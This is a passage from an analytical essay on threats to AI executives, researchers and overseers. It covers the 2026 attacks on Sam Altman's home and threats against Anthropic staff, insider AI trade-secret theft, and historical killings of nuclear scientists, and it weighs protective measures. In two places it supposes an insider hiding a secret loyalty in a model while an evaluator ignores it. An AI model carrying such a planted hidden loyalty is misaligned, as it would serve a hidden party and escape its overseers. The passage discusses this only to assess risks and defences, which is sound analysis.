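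Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, promised to improve crops faster than geneticists could and won Stalin's support. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov defended genetics and gradually lost his freedom to work. Officials stopped him from travelling abroad after 1933. In 1939, an international congress of geneticists in Edinburgh elected him its president, but the Soviet authorities did not let him attend. The secret police arrested him in August 1940 during a plant-collecting trip and accused him of spying and sabotage. A court sentenced him to death in 1941. The authorities later commuted the sentence to 20 years, but he died in prison in January 1943 after long starvation. In 1948, with Stalin's backing, Lysenko had genetics driven out of Soviet science, and the field did not recover there until the 1960s.

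Vavilov's importance did not protect him. Because the state cared so much about harvests, a scientific disagreement about crops became a question of loyalty, and Vavilov had no independent employer or court to turn to. The Soviet Union lost Vavilov and much of its ability to find out that Lysenko was wrong. A government that punished AI researchers for reporting that a favoured system was unsafe could make the same mistake.

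Democracies have treated experts far less brutally, but they have also damaged their own interests. In 1950, the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. It kept him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he became a founder of the Chinese missile programme. This history is relevant to the NSA's proposal because people whose jobs require a clearance can lose those jobs if officials withdraw it.

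Reports from China since 2025 describe much milder restrictions than Vavilov faced. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage over China. They had in mind Canada's 2018 arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States. The same month, The Information reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports.

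A year later, the Financial Times reported a more direct restriction, saying that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to the American company Meta. The state was using travel limits to keep control of a business deal as well as to protect secrets.

These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources and do not show how many people the restrictions affect. The advice to avoid the United States may also have protected some of those who received it. But an engineer without a passport cannot easily take a job abroad, which makes it harder to refuse an order at home. Such limits also reduce contact between Chinese and foreign researchers, including those working on safety, the area where the two countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

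## Who threatens the people who build and oversee AI?

Vavilov and Qian had to fear their own governments. People who build or oversee AI today may also have to deal with violent strangers, thieves, foreign spies and disloyal colleagues. Several groups include key people:

- Executives decide what a company builds and releases, and whether it refuses an improper demand.
- Leading researchers know methods that competitors would pay for.
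- Security staff with high access can guard a model's weights or let someone copy them.
- Board members can dismiss a chief executive who abuses the position.
- Regulators can block a dangerous model or wave it through.
- Outside evaluators, such as METR, tell governments and the public what a model can do.
- Whistleblowers reveal what a company or government would rather hide.

People can join the last group overnight. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had given such warnings before but attracted far less attention. Coxon warned of a danger that the companies themselves discuss. Someone who revealed a secret might become just as famous, and powerful people would have more reason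 to silence or discredit them.

The threats differ in what the person behind them wants:

| Aim | Likely source | Evidence from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Lone attackers, foreign intelligence services | Attempted murder charges over the attack on Sam Altman's home; killings by states are an inference from other fields |
| Frighten | Lone attackers, criminals | Threats against Anthropic's staff; shots at a city councillor's home |
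| Recruit | Foreign intelligence services, competitors | One conviction for stealing Google's secrets to benefit China; a civil suit by xAI |
| Blackmail | Criminals, foreign intelligence services | Inferred from espionage in other fields |
| Discredit | Rivals, insiders, foreign intelligence services | Inferred from the harm that suspicion has done in other fields |

Lone attackers tend to choose famous people, but a spy may gain more by targeting an obscure engineer with access to the files the spy wants.

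### The attacks of 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that it set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

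Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge kept him in custody. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026).

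His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis makes him eligible for diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. In July the defence was not asking for diversion, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In late October, Lin's *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (2026) still listed his plea as not guilty.

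The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) traces his online activity from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened human existence, and then to support for martyrdom. If the defence is right about the psychosis, this history may reflect his illness as much as the ideas he had picked up.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a suspected shooting from a car near Altman's home. There is little evidence that he was the target, though news reports presented it as a second attack on him. Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) notes that the police statement mentioned neither Altman nor a motive, and Fortune (2026) says it is unclear whether he was the target. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police released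 both suspects while they investigated, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

The motive was much clearer in Indianapolis, where on 6 April someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note with the words "no data centers". The Soufan Center cites a study by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects more attacks on local officials as executives become harder to reach. AI companies already spend millions of dollars a year protecting their leaders, while most councillors have no protection. The attack on Gibson shows that local officials are already exposed, but it came before the one on Altman, so it does not show that attackers have shifted from executives to officials.

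Anthropic has faced a series of threats that ended without violence. On 15 April, a man got into the lobby of its San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". Police made no arrest. *Public AI Blow Back*, a forum post that quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, includes the man's statement that he needed to warn someone, which some later reports omit. He may have been making a threat or may have believed he was preventing a murder.

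That same month, Lin reports, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false identity allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children. Police classified this as a terroristic threat but made no arrest. The man accused Anthropic of stealing his work. In June, a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Neither man seems to have been motivated by fear of superintelligence.

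In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and reported the man to the police. He later told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking and was embarrassed. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic would not show the police the messages, citing its policy. Withholding messages protects users' privacy, but it makes it harder for the police to tell whether a user was joking or planning an attack.

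### Have threats really increased sevenfold?

Online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold from late February to May 2026, according to Liferaft, a security intelligence firm. This is the most widely quoted figure on such threats, but it does not show how many of the people making them meant to act or were able to.

The figure also includes threats against data centres, so it doesn't show how much threats against people rose. If Liferaft had found 100 threats in February, 20 of them against executives and the rest against data centres, and 700 in May, 40 of them against executives, the total would have risen sevenfold while threats against executives only doubled. Lin also gives only the ratio, and a rise from 10 threats to 70 would be much less alarming than a rise from 1,000 to 7,000.

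Three months is too short a period to establish a trend, especially when it includes the attack on Altman, which set off a lot of angry talk online. Liferaft also has a commercial interest in the result, since frightened companies buy more security. The count may still be right, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what Liferaft counts as a threat and how it searches for threats.

A separate Soufan Center survey of online comments about AI found that a small but growing number were violent, and that the most common threat was to sabotage data centres. So threats probably increased in the spring of 2026, but it is unclear how much of the increase was in threats against people.

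Police records also will not establish whether threats are increasing. Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments across the country and keeps track of people who worry its security team, so police may record more threats even if people make no more than before.

### Spying and theft by staff

Evidence about insiders is better because some cases have gone to court. An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access, who may act willingly, under pressure or without realising whom they are helping.

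In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China.

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. Such a short sentence may not deter someone who expects to build a company on what they steal.

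Ding's case also suggests how a state can recruit people without sending a spy to approach them. An earlier indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice summarises, describes Chinese talent programmes that offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge home from abroad. Ding had his own technology company and allegedly prepared an application to a programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A state that makes such offers publicly can wait for people with access to come forward. Many researchers move home for ordinary reasons and steal nothing, so applying to such a programme is by itself poor evidence of spying.

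In February 2026, American prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says they moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. These are so far only allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) says the Google secrets concerned a processor for its Pixel phones, so the case is only loosely related to frontier AI.

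Competitors can benefit from theft too. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he stole secrets about its AI system Grok to take to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint says he left three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted the theft in writing. This is only xAI's side of a civil dispute, but if it is accurate, high pay is not enough to keep researchers from stealing.

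Neither criminal case involved the weights of a frontier model, which would be far more valuable to a rival state than designs for a phone chip. That is only mildly reassuring, because prosecutors can charge only the thieves whom investigators catch. Anthropic told investors that people had tried to obtain its confidential information by physical and digital means, but published few details.

Outside criminals can attack companies. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that politically motivated hackers increasingly use data theft and ransomware against AI companies. It also says that weak American privacy laws make it easy to find and publish executives' personal details. Like Liferaft, RANE has a commercial interest in such warnings. A hacker who stole personnel files might use them to blackmail an employee, but this is an inference. No cases are known, but that is weak evidence that it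 never happens, since both the blackmailer and the victim usually want to keep it secret.

### Removing a leader by rumour

An enemy could also try to remove a leader just by casting suspicion on them. Qian lost his security clearance over alleged communist ties, and a rumour that an AI company's chief executive was working for a foreign intelligence service could do similar damage.

The board could not ignore such a rumour, because a chief executive under foreign influence would be a serious danger. Finding out whether the rumour was true might take weeks or months, and the board might need the government's help to clear the person's name. A chief executive who kept the job partly because officials had vouched for them might find it harder to refuse those officials later.

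### Why the AI safety movement rejects violence

Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. After the attack, PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer quotes social media users outside the movement who joked about the firebombing or asked where they could contribute to bail. The Soufan Center found a limited but notable number of messages supporting the attack, far fewer than after the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024.

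Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, opposes such attacks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Opponents often say that anyone who really believed in this danger would have to approve of violence. He replies that violence could not prevent the danger.

He argues that a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in California. Stopping one person or company would not stop development elsewhere. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. If one researcher failed to make a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

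Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success is worth something. Closing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome a little, not save 5% of humanity.

He adds that violence makes a movement lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often. Research on this mostly covers mass campaigns against governments, so it applies only loosely to a single attacker. But the movement wants legislation and treaties, which require support from the same people an attack would frighten. Threats could also make AI companies more secretive, making it harder for employees with doubts to speak to outsiders.

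Yudkowsky's other objection is moral. Laws also rest on force, but people can learn what the law demands and avoid punishment. They have no such way to stay safe if any stranger might decide to attack them. He therefore supports an international treaty that states would enforce, as a last resort, with air strikes on illegal data centres. Some critics say this is a disguised call for unlawful violence. He answers that states should announce such measures in advance so that nobody has to use them. The difference between enforcing a treaty and throwing a firebomb is clear enough, although an air strike on another country could still start a war.

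Some staff at AI companies are key people even if Yudkowsky is right that the companies can replace almost anyone. They matter less to someone who wants to stop AI by force, who would have to stop everyone, than to those who want to steal AI or misuse it. A spy needs only one employee who can copy the weights, and someone planning to hide a secret loyalty in a model might need only one evaluator willing to ignore it.

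Arguments about what violence can achieve will not persuade everyone, least of all someone experiencing psychosis. Some people therefore want the movement and the industry to change how they talk. Tech Policy Press argues that apocalyptic language can make people more willing to take extreme action, and notes that industry leaders have often led the way in using it. After the attack on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

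Transformer doubts that warnings of disaster are the main problem. Climate campaigners have issued them for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, perhaps because their movement gave angry people something useful to do. People who believe that AI could kill everyone cannot honestly stop saying so, but they can refuse to talk as if violence were an answer. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

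## What do past attacks on nuclear scientists show?

No government is known to have killed anyone to hold back a rival's AI. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, another technology that governments feared and that depended on scarce expertise. Governments began plotting against nuclear scientists before anyone had built a bomb.

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. The states responsible include the United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The scientists worked for nine national programmes, and those targeted since 1950 worked most often for Egypt's, Iraq's and Iran's.

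This definition covers very different acts. At the end of the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, partly to put them to work. In 1980, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. An earlier count that Whitlark presented at the University of Notre Dame had 48 killings. NDISC, the university's international security centre, quotes Whitlark as saying that 48 is a small number if the tactic works and a large one if it doesn't.

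Jordan and Whitlark doubt that attacking nuclear scientists works. They conclude that losing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and may make a country want nuclear weapons more. Dead scientists can become martyrs, and public anger can strengthen the government that employed them. Researchers cannot tell from the data how long the delays last, because states often also use sanctions, sabotage or diplomacy against the same programme. The cases also reveal little about whether great powers would attack each other's experts, since Egypt, Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

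### Moe Berg and Werner Heisenberg

In autumn 1942, the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe feared that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the scientific leader of the American bomb project, and suggested kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland. William Tobey, a former official on the US National Security Council, tells the story in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012).

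Officials ignored the idea until late 1943, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr showed a sketch by Heisenberg to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer assured Groves that the sketch did not show a workable weapon, but Groves decided to act anyway. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, considered a plan to seize Heisenberg, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine there.

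In December 1944, the OSS instead sent Moe Berg, a retired baseball catcher, to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*, Berg carried a pistol and a cyanide capsule, and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he heard any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. But Berg's German was rusty and he had no training in physics, so he probably relied partly on the faces of the scientists around him. Nobody looked alarmed, and he did not use the pistol.

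Tobey writes that Berg heard Heisenberg lament Germany's coming defeat at a dinner later that week, and that this ended American interest in killing Heisenberg. The CIA's account, *Moe Berg*, places the remark at the lecture.

Killing Heisenberg would have achieved almost nothing, because the German project was far from producing a bomb. Bethe later said the plan might have made sense in 1942 but no longer did by 1944. Several of the Manhattan Project's scientists had studied with Heisenberg, yet they overestimated his part in the German programme. If people who knew him personally could make that mistake, a foreign intelligence service could easily misjudge which engineers a secret AI project depends on.

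### Iran from 2010 to 2020

In January 2010, a bomb on a parked motorcycle killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in Tehran. That November, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to the cars of two nuclear scientists on the same morning. Majid Shahriari died, but Fereydoon Abbasi heard the bomb hit his car and escaped with injuries. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and another car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012. In November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the suspected leader of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons.

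Iran blamed Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*, unnamed American officials confirmed Israel's role in Fakhrizadeh's death. The number of victims is also uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists killed between 2007 and June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six.

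These killings did not stop the programme. Abbasi became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation the year after the attempt on his life. When Fakhrizadeh died, the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel said that no individual was crucial any more (Krzyzaniak, 2020, *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that Fakhrizadeh had been a key figure in weapons research before 2004. He did not seem decisive in the later advances in uranium enrichment, which produces the material for a bomb. Fakhrizadeh had rare knowledge, but much of Iran's progress now came from other people's work.

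Five days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament and Guardian Council passed a law requiring the country to enrich more uranium, to enrich it to a higher level, and to restrict inspections if sanctions remained. The Arms Control Association thinks the killing probably sped up the law. But the Washington Institute's *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law* argues that the law had limited influence on the government's decisions, because the government later expanded the programme beyond what parliament had required. The killing gave the law's supporters an opportunity, but it is much harder to show that the killing caused the expansion.

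Killing its scientists also gave Iran a better excuse for secrecy. Krzyzaniak recounts that international inspectors had long wanted to interview Fakhrizadeh, but Iran had refused because this might help someone kill him. Tobey argues that inspectors need to know who the key scientists are and talk to them, or they will miss much of what a programme is doing. An agreement to limit AI might also require inspectors to question researchers. If a state had started killing researchers, other states would have good reason to hide the names of theirs.

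### The open killings of June 2025

Israel had prepared a much larger attack by the time it went to war with Iran on 13 June 2025. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes how Israel chose ten senior scientists in November 2024 and tracked their homes and habits for months. Israel killed nine of them at the same moment, as they slept, so that none could warn the others, and killed the tenth a few hours later. At least 14 scientists died during the war, including Abbasi, who had survived the bomb in 2010.

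Jordan and Whitlark consider this attack unusual because Israel immediately claimed responsibility and combined the killings with air strikes on nuclear sites. States had mostly killed scientists one at a time and in secret, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation.

The Institute for Science and International Security identified up to 19 dead. Eleven were on a list the Israeli army published, and their average age was 60. Six of the eleven were experts in explosives or in setting them off, and four were experts in neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction. Less is known about the other eight. One of them was a prominent AI expert who died from an explosion in a neighbouring building and may not have been a target.

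The institute thinks Iran will recover much more slowly than it did from the earlier killings. Iran was so afraid of leaks that probably only a few people in the programme knew how all the parts were supposed to fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive and used social media to threaten scientists who might take over the work. In response to the threat, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families into guarded villas.

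Official statements are less helpful. An Israeli military spokesman claimed in JNS's *Israel believes Iranian nuclear program was set back by years* that nobody could replace the dead scientists, while an Iranian official said that hundreds could. Both had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five scientists, was more measured, saying that they had been key people and that replacing them would take time.

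Estimates of the delay vary widely. In the weeks after the attack, Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set Iran back "by many years", while the Pentagon estimated one to two years (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). Israel and the United States attacked again in 2026, and an airstrike that March killed another nuclear engineer. In August, the physicist James Acton nevertheless told reporters that Iran could probably build a bomb in less than a year (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). The same article reports that satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment.

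All these figures cover the bombing as well as the killings, so they do not show how much the deaths contributed. Al Majalla judges that Iran will need years to replace the expertise it lost, but that the loss is not permanent. If Acton is right, Iran was not years away from a bomb even after losing so many specialists. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert, still thought in November 2026 that Iran had enough knowledge, staff and equipment to rebuild, according to *По ядерной программе Ирана нанесен удар, но потенциал сохранился* (Кенер, 2026). But unless Iran visibly tries to build a weapon, nobody can observe how well its remaining designers would manage.

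The attacks may also have made Iran more determined. Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said in July 2026 that the dominant voices in Iran now considered nuclear weapons necessary (Ynet, *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear*, 2026). The previous month, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reported that Western officials saw a greater risk of a secret weapons effort than before the first strikes. This fits what Jordan and Whitlark would expect, though two wars would probably have hardened Iranian opinion even if no scientist had died.

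### Does it matter who dies, and when?

Tobey thinks killing a few scientists can at most delay a nuclear programme, because hundreds of key people work on it. He suggests that if Groves had died, the army would very likely have found another hard-driving manager. An attacker would also have to predict whose skills the programme will need next. As a programme matures, engineers can become more important than scientists, and the technicians who run the machines may matter most.

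The historian Alex Wellerstein is less sure that such attacks fail. He argues in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (2012) that an organisation's structure matters more than its size. A large project can suffer more from losing a person who connects groups that otherwise know little about each other's work than from losing a building. Such people also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which approaches have failed and why.

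Wellerstein asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project had lost Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of its leading physicists. The answer depends on the date:

| Date of their deaths | State of the project | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1942 | The main work has hardly begun, and other physicists could take over | Small |
| Summer 1944 | The Los Alamos laboratory is reorganising to solve its hardest problem | A delay of many months, perhaps longer |
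| July 1945 | The work is nearly finished | Small |

In early 1942, the three were already exceptional physicists, but they had not yet learned much about the project that a successor wouldn't know. Wellerstein is not certain that others would have done as well, since few people had their ability.

By the summer of 1944, replacing them would have been much harder. Los Alamos had learned that a simple gun design would not work with reactor-made plutonium. The whole laboratory was reorganised to develop implosion, which uses explosives to crush the plutonium evenly. Newcomers would have had to learn why the gun design had failed while directing the work on implosion. The three also kept up the morale of thousands of people. Wellerstein thinks that without them the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945.

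By July 1945, the Manhattan Project was close to its first test. Its leaders knew more than ever, but the remaining work depended much less on their knowledge, so others could have finished it. A person's importance therefore depends on how many decisions still require their knowledge rather than on how much they know.

Tobey and Wellerstein disagree less than they seem to. Tobey mainly denies that killings can stop a programme, while Wellerstein argues that killings at the right moment can badly delay one. Tobey also accepts that people's importance changes over time. They do disagree about whether an attacker could know enough to choose the right person at the right time. The Heisenberg case supports Tobey's doubts. The attack of June 2025 shows that a state can find and reach many senior people at once, but not that they were the people Iran most needed.

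Neither recommends the tactic. Wellerstein warns that other countries copy new methods of attack, as they did with car bombs, and that a state that kills foreign scientists puts its own at risk. The United States would be especially exposed if AI researchers became targets, because so many leading ones work there.

### How the United States protected its nuclear scientists

Groves took the danger of assassination seriously enough to give bodyguards to about half a dozen leading scientists. Laura Fermi, quoted by Wellerstein, compared the rules for her husband to those a mother might set for a teenage daughter. Enrico Fermi could not walk alone in the evening, or drive without an escort to a laboratory 20 miles away. The Fermis became good friends with his bodyguard.

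Oppenheimer faced similar restrictions. In July 1943, Groves asked him not to fly, not to drive more than a few miles and not to travel on lonely roads without protection (Groves, *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, 1943). Groves also wanted him to have a government-paid guard when driving in town, especially after dark. Some of these rules also protected against ordinary accidents, which could have harmed the project as much as a murder. There is little sign that anyone tried to kill these scientists, so it is impossible to tell whether the bodyguards prevented an attack.

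After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme, worried at first about scientists who might choose to work for the Soviet Union. In 1951, it also began to worry about loyal scientists, because its security staff thought that Soviet forces might overrun parts of Europe and capture Americans visiting there. The commission therefore started to review each trip to Europe by anyone with access to its most sensitive secrets, to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

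This became awkward when Bohr invited nearly two dozen Americans with high-level nuclear clearances to a conference on quantum physics in Copenhagen. The commission debated how much of its programme existed only in their heads. It decided to have the State Department revoke their visas if too many of them, or the most important ones, tried to go. Wellerstein does not think this ever happened. The plan would have confined loyal people for their own protection, much as the Chinese advice against travel to the United States may do to AI researchers today.

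### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Some of Wellerstein's argument applies directly to AI. AI developers also have people who connect separate teams, and they have unwritten knowledge, such as which training methods looked promising and then failed at a larger scale. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that change which people are pivotal and what an attacker would want from them.

Because a model can be copied, its creators become less pivotal once they have trained it. A company could keep running the model on any number of machines even if the whole team died. But copying makes insiders more pivotal if they control access to the weights or could build a secret loyalty into the model. An engineer who hands over the weights gives away a finished product, whereas a kidnapped bomb designer could only help a state begin to build a weapon. An attacker therefore has more reason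 to bribe or blackmail such insiders than to kill them.

Most AI researchers are less pivotal to the field because researchers move between companies and take much of their unwritten knowledge with them. Several developers come to share that knowledge, so killing one company's best team would probably slow AI progress only a little, though it could ruin the company. A secret national project would make its staff more pivotal, because they could not leave as easily and fewer outsiders would know what they know.

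Most AI experts are civilians in private firms, which makes them easier to find and reach. Many publish papers, speak at conferences and list their previous jobs online, so a foreign agency could learn a good deal about their work without using spies. Groves could assign Fermi a military bodyguard, while a company has to buy protection and persuade its staff to accept it. Being civilians in private firms does not make any of these experts more or less pivotal, and whether an enemy could lawfully attack them in wartime is a separate question.

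As AI does more of the research, ordinary researchers become less pivotal. AI systems also do much of their work in text and code, which can leave records that help a successor take over. But the few people who direct these systems, allocate computing power and check the results become more pivotal, especially if nobody else understands the work well.

AI projects may therefore be most vulnerable when AI does most of the research but still depends on a few people's judgement. Leading developers could be in or near that period now, if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Once it does, killing researchers would slow development much less, just as killing the atomic bomb's designers would have had less effect by July 1945. The people who could stop a project or change its aims would remain crucial for as long as the AI obeyed them.

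A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iran. Iran has worked on nuclear technology for decades, so losing three months makes little difference. If the American lead in AI is only about 90 days, a delay of that length could erase it. That might tempt a rival to attack at a critical moment, although the rival would risk retaliation from a nuclear power and might not know whom to target.

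The nuclear cases also show only whether a programme survives, which leaves out much of what makes someone pivotal in AI. A company might replace a murdered safety researcher or chief executive within weeks and release its next model on time. But the successor might accept a test result that the predecessor would have rejected, or a government demand that the predecessor would have refused. Soviet crop science similarly continued after Vavilov's arrest, but under Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics.

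## How can key people be protected?

An organisation can make its key people harder to attack, bribe or threaten, or it can arrange its work so that less depends on them. Either way, it must first identify them, and job titles are a poor guide. It can ask what would go wrong if someone disappeared for three months, and what that person could do alone if bribed or threatened. For example, a company might struggle without its chief executive, who may have no direct access to the model weights. It could soon replace the administrator who controls that access, but a corrupt administrator could do enormous damage within hours.

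The organisation then has to judge who might be a danger to each of these people. Angry messages are weak evidence of this. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked American public figures or come close to doing so, and reported in 1999 that fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Behaviour such as repeatedly trying to get near the target is usually a better sign of danger.

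Protective measures should fit the threat. Guards do little to stop a foreign agency from bribing an engineer, and a background check does nothing to protect a councillor after someone has shot at their house. Staff then need to rehearse the measures, because a plan can depend on an assumption nobody thought to question.

In late summer 2026, the security guards who patrol the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*, Anthropic told its San Francisco employees to stay away as a precaution. The American Prospect quotes the president of the guards' union asking who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. The safety of the two companies' staff thus depended partly on a pay dispute between a contractor and its guards.

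Regular reviews of each person's protection also matter, because the need for it can fall as well as rise. A researcher who left the field two years ago may no longer know anything a spy would want, and would probably prefer to live without guards.

### What each measure is for

| Measure | Purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Deter attackers, or delay them until the police arrive | Bribery and blackmail |
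| Home security | Protect people outside the office, and those who live with them | Pressure on relatives elsewhere |
| Travel security | Keep people away from places where criminals or a hostile state could reach them | Confinement by their own government |
| Threat reporting | Bring warnings together, so that someone notices when several concern the same person | Attackers who give no warning |
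| Family support | Make it harder to reach people through their relatives | Relatives in countries where the employer can do little |
| Vetting | Find debts, ties or secrets that someone could exploit | Problems that begin after the check |
| Help for staff under pressure | Give people a way out that does not require betraying anyone | People who want to sell secrets |

Famous executives mostly need physical protection. Little-known engineers and evaluators are more likely to need family support, careful vetting and someone they can ask for help.

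Vetting is slow and could exclude many of the best researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that an ordinary government background check can take months or years, as investigators review finances and criminal records and sometimes interview friends and relatives. By some measures, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never pass. Excluding them would deprive a project of talent and could lead some to work for a rival, as happened when the United States excluded Qian.

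A check made at hiring also becomes outdated. After Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency secrets in 2013, the agency began to treat every employee as a possible risk, watching for unusual behaviour and commissioning independent audits. Such monitoring can catch someone stealing secrets, but it can also make honest employees afraid to admit they are in trouble.

Blackmail works only while the victim has more to lose by telling the truth than by giving in. An employer can make telling the truth less risky by promising that people who promptly report a blackmail attempt will keep their jobs, even if they have to reveal a debt or an affair. The promise is more believable if the adviser who hears the report has no say over promotions or access. The employer can also offer practical help, such as a lawyer or an emergency loan. It cannot promise to overlook a crime, so people who would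 have to reveal one will still have reason to stay silent.

### Frazier's three proposals

Most of this is work for employers. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 led the legal scholar Kevin Frazier to ask what the US government should do, in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025). He points out that the United States guards the chips, data, algorithms and energy that AI needs, but has no clear strategy to protect the experts. He makes three proposals.

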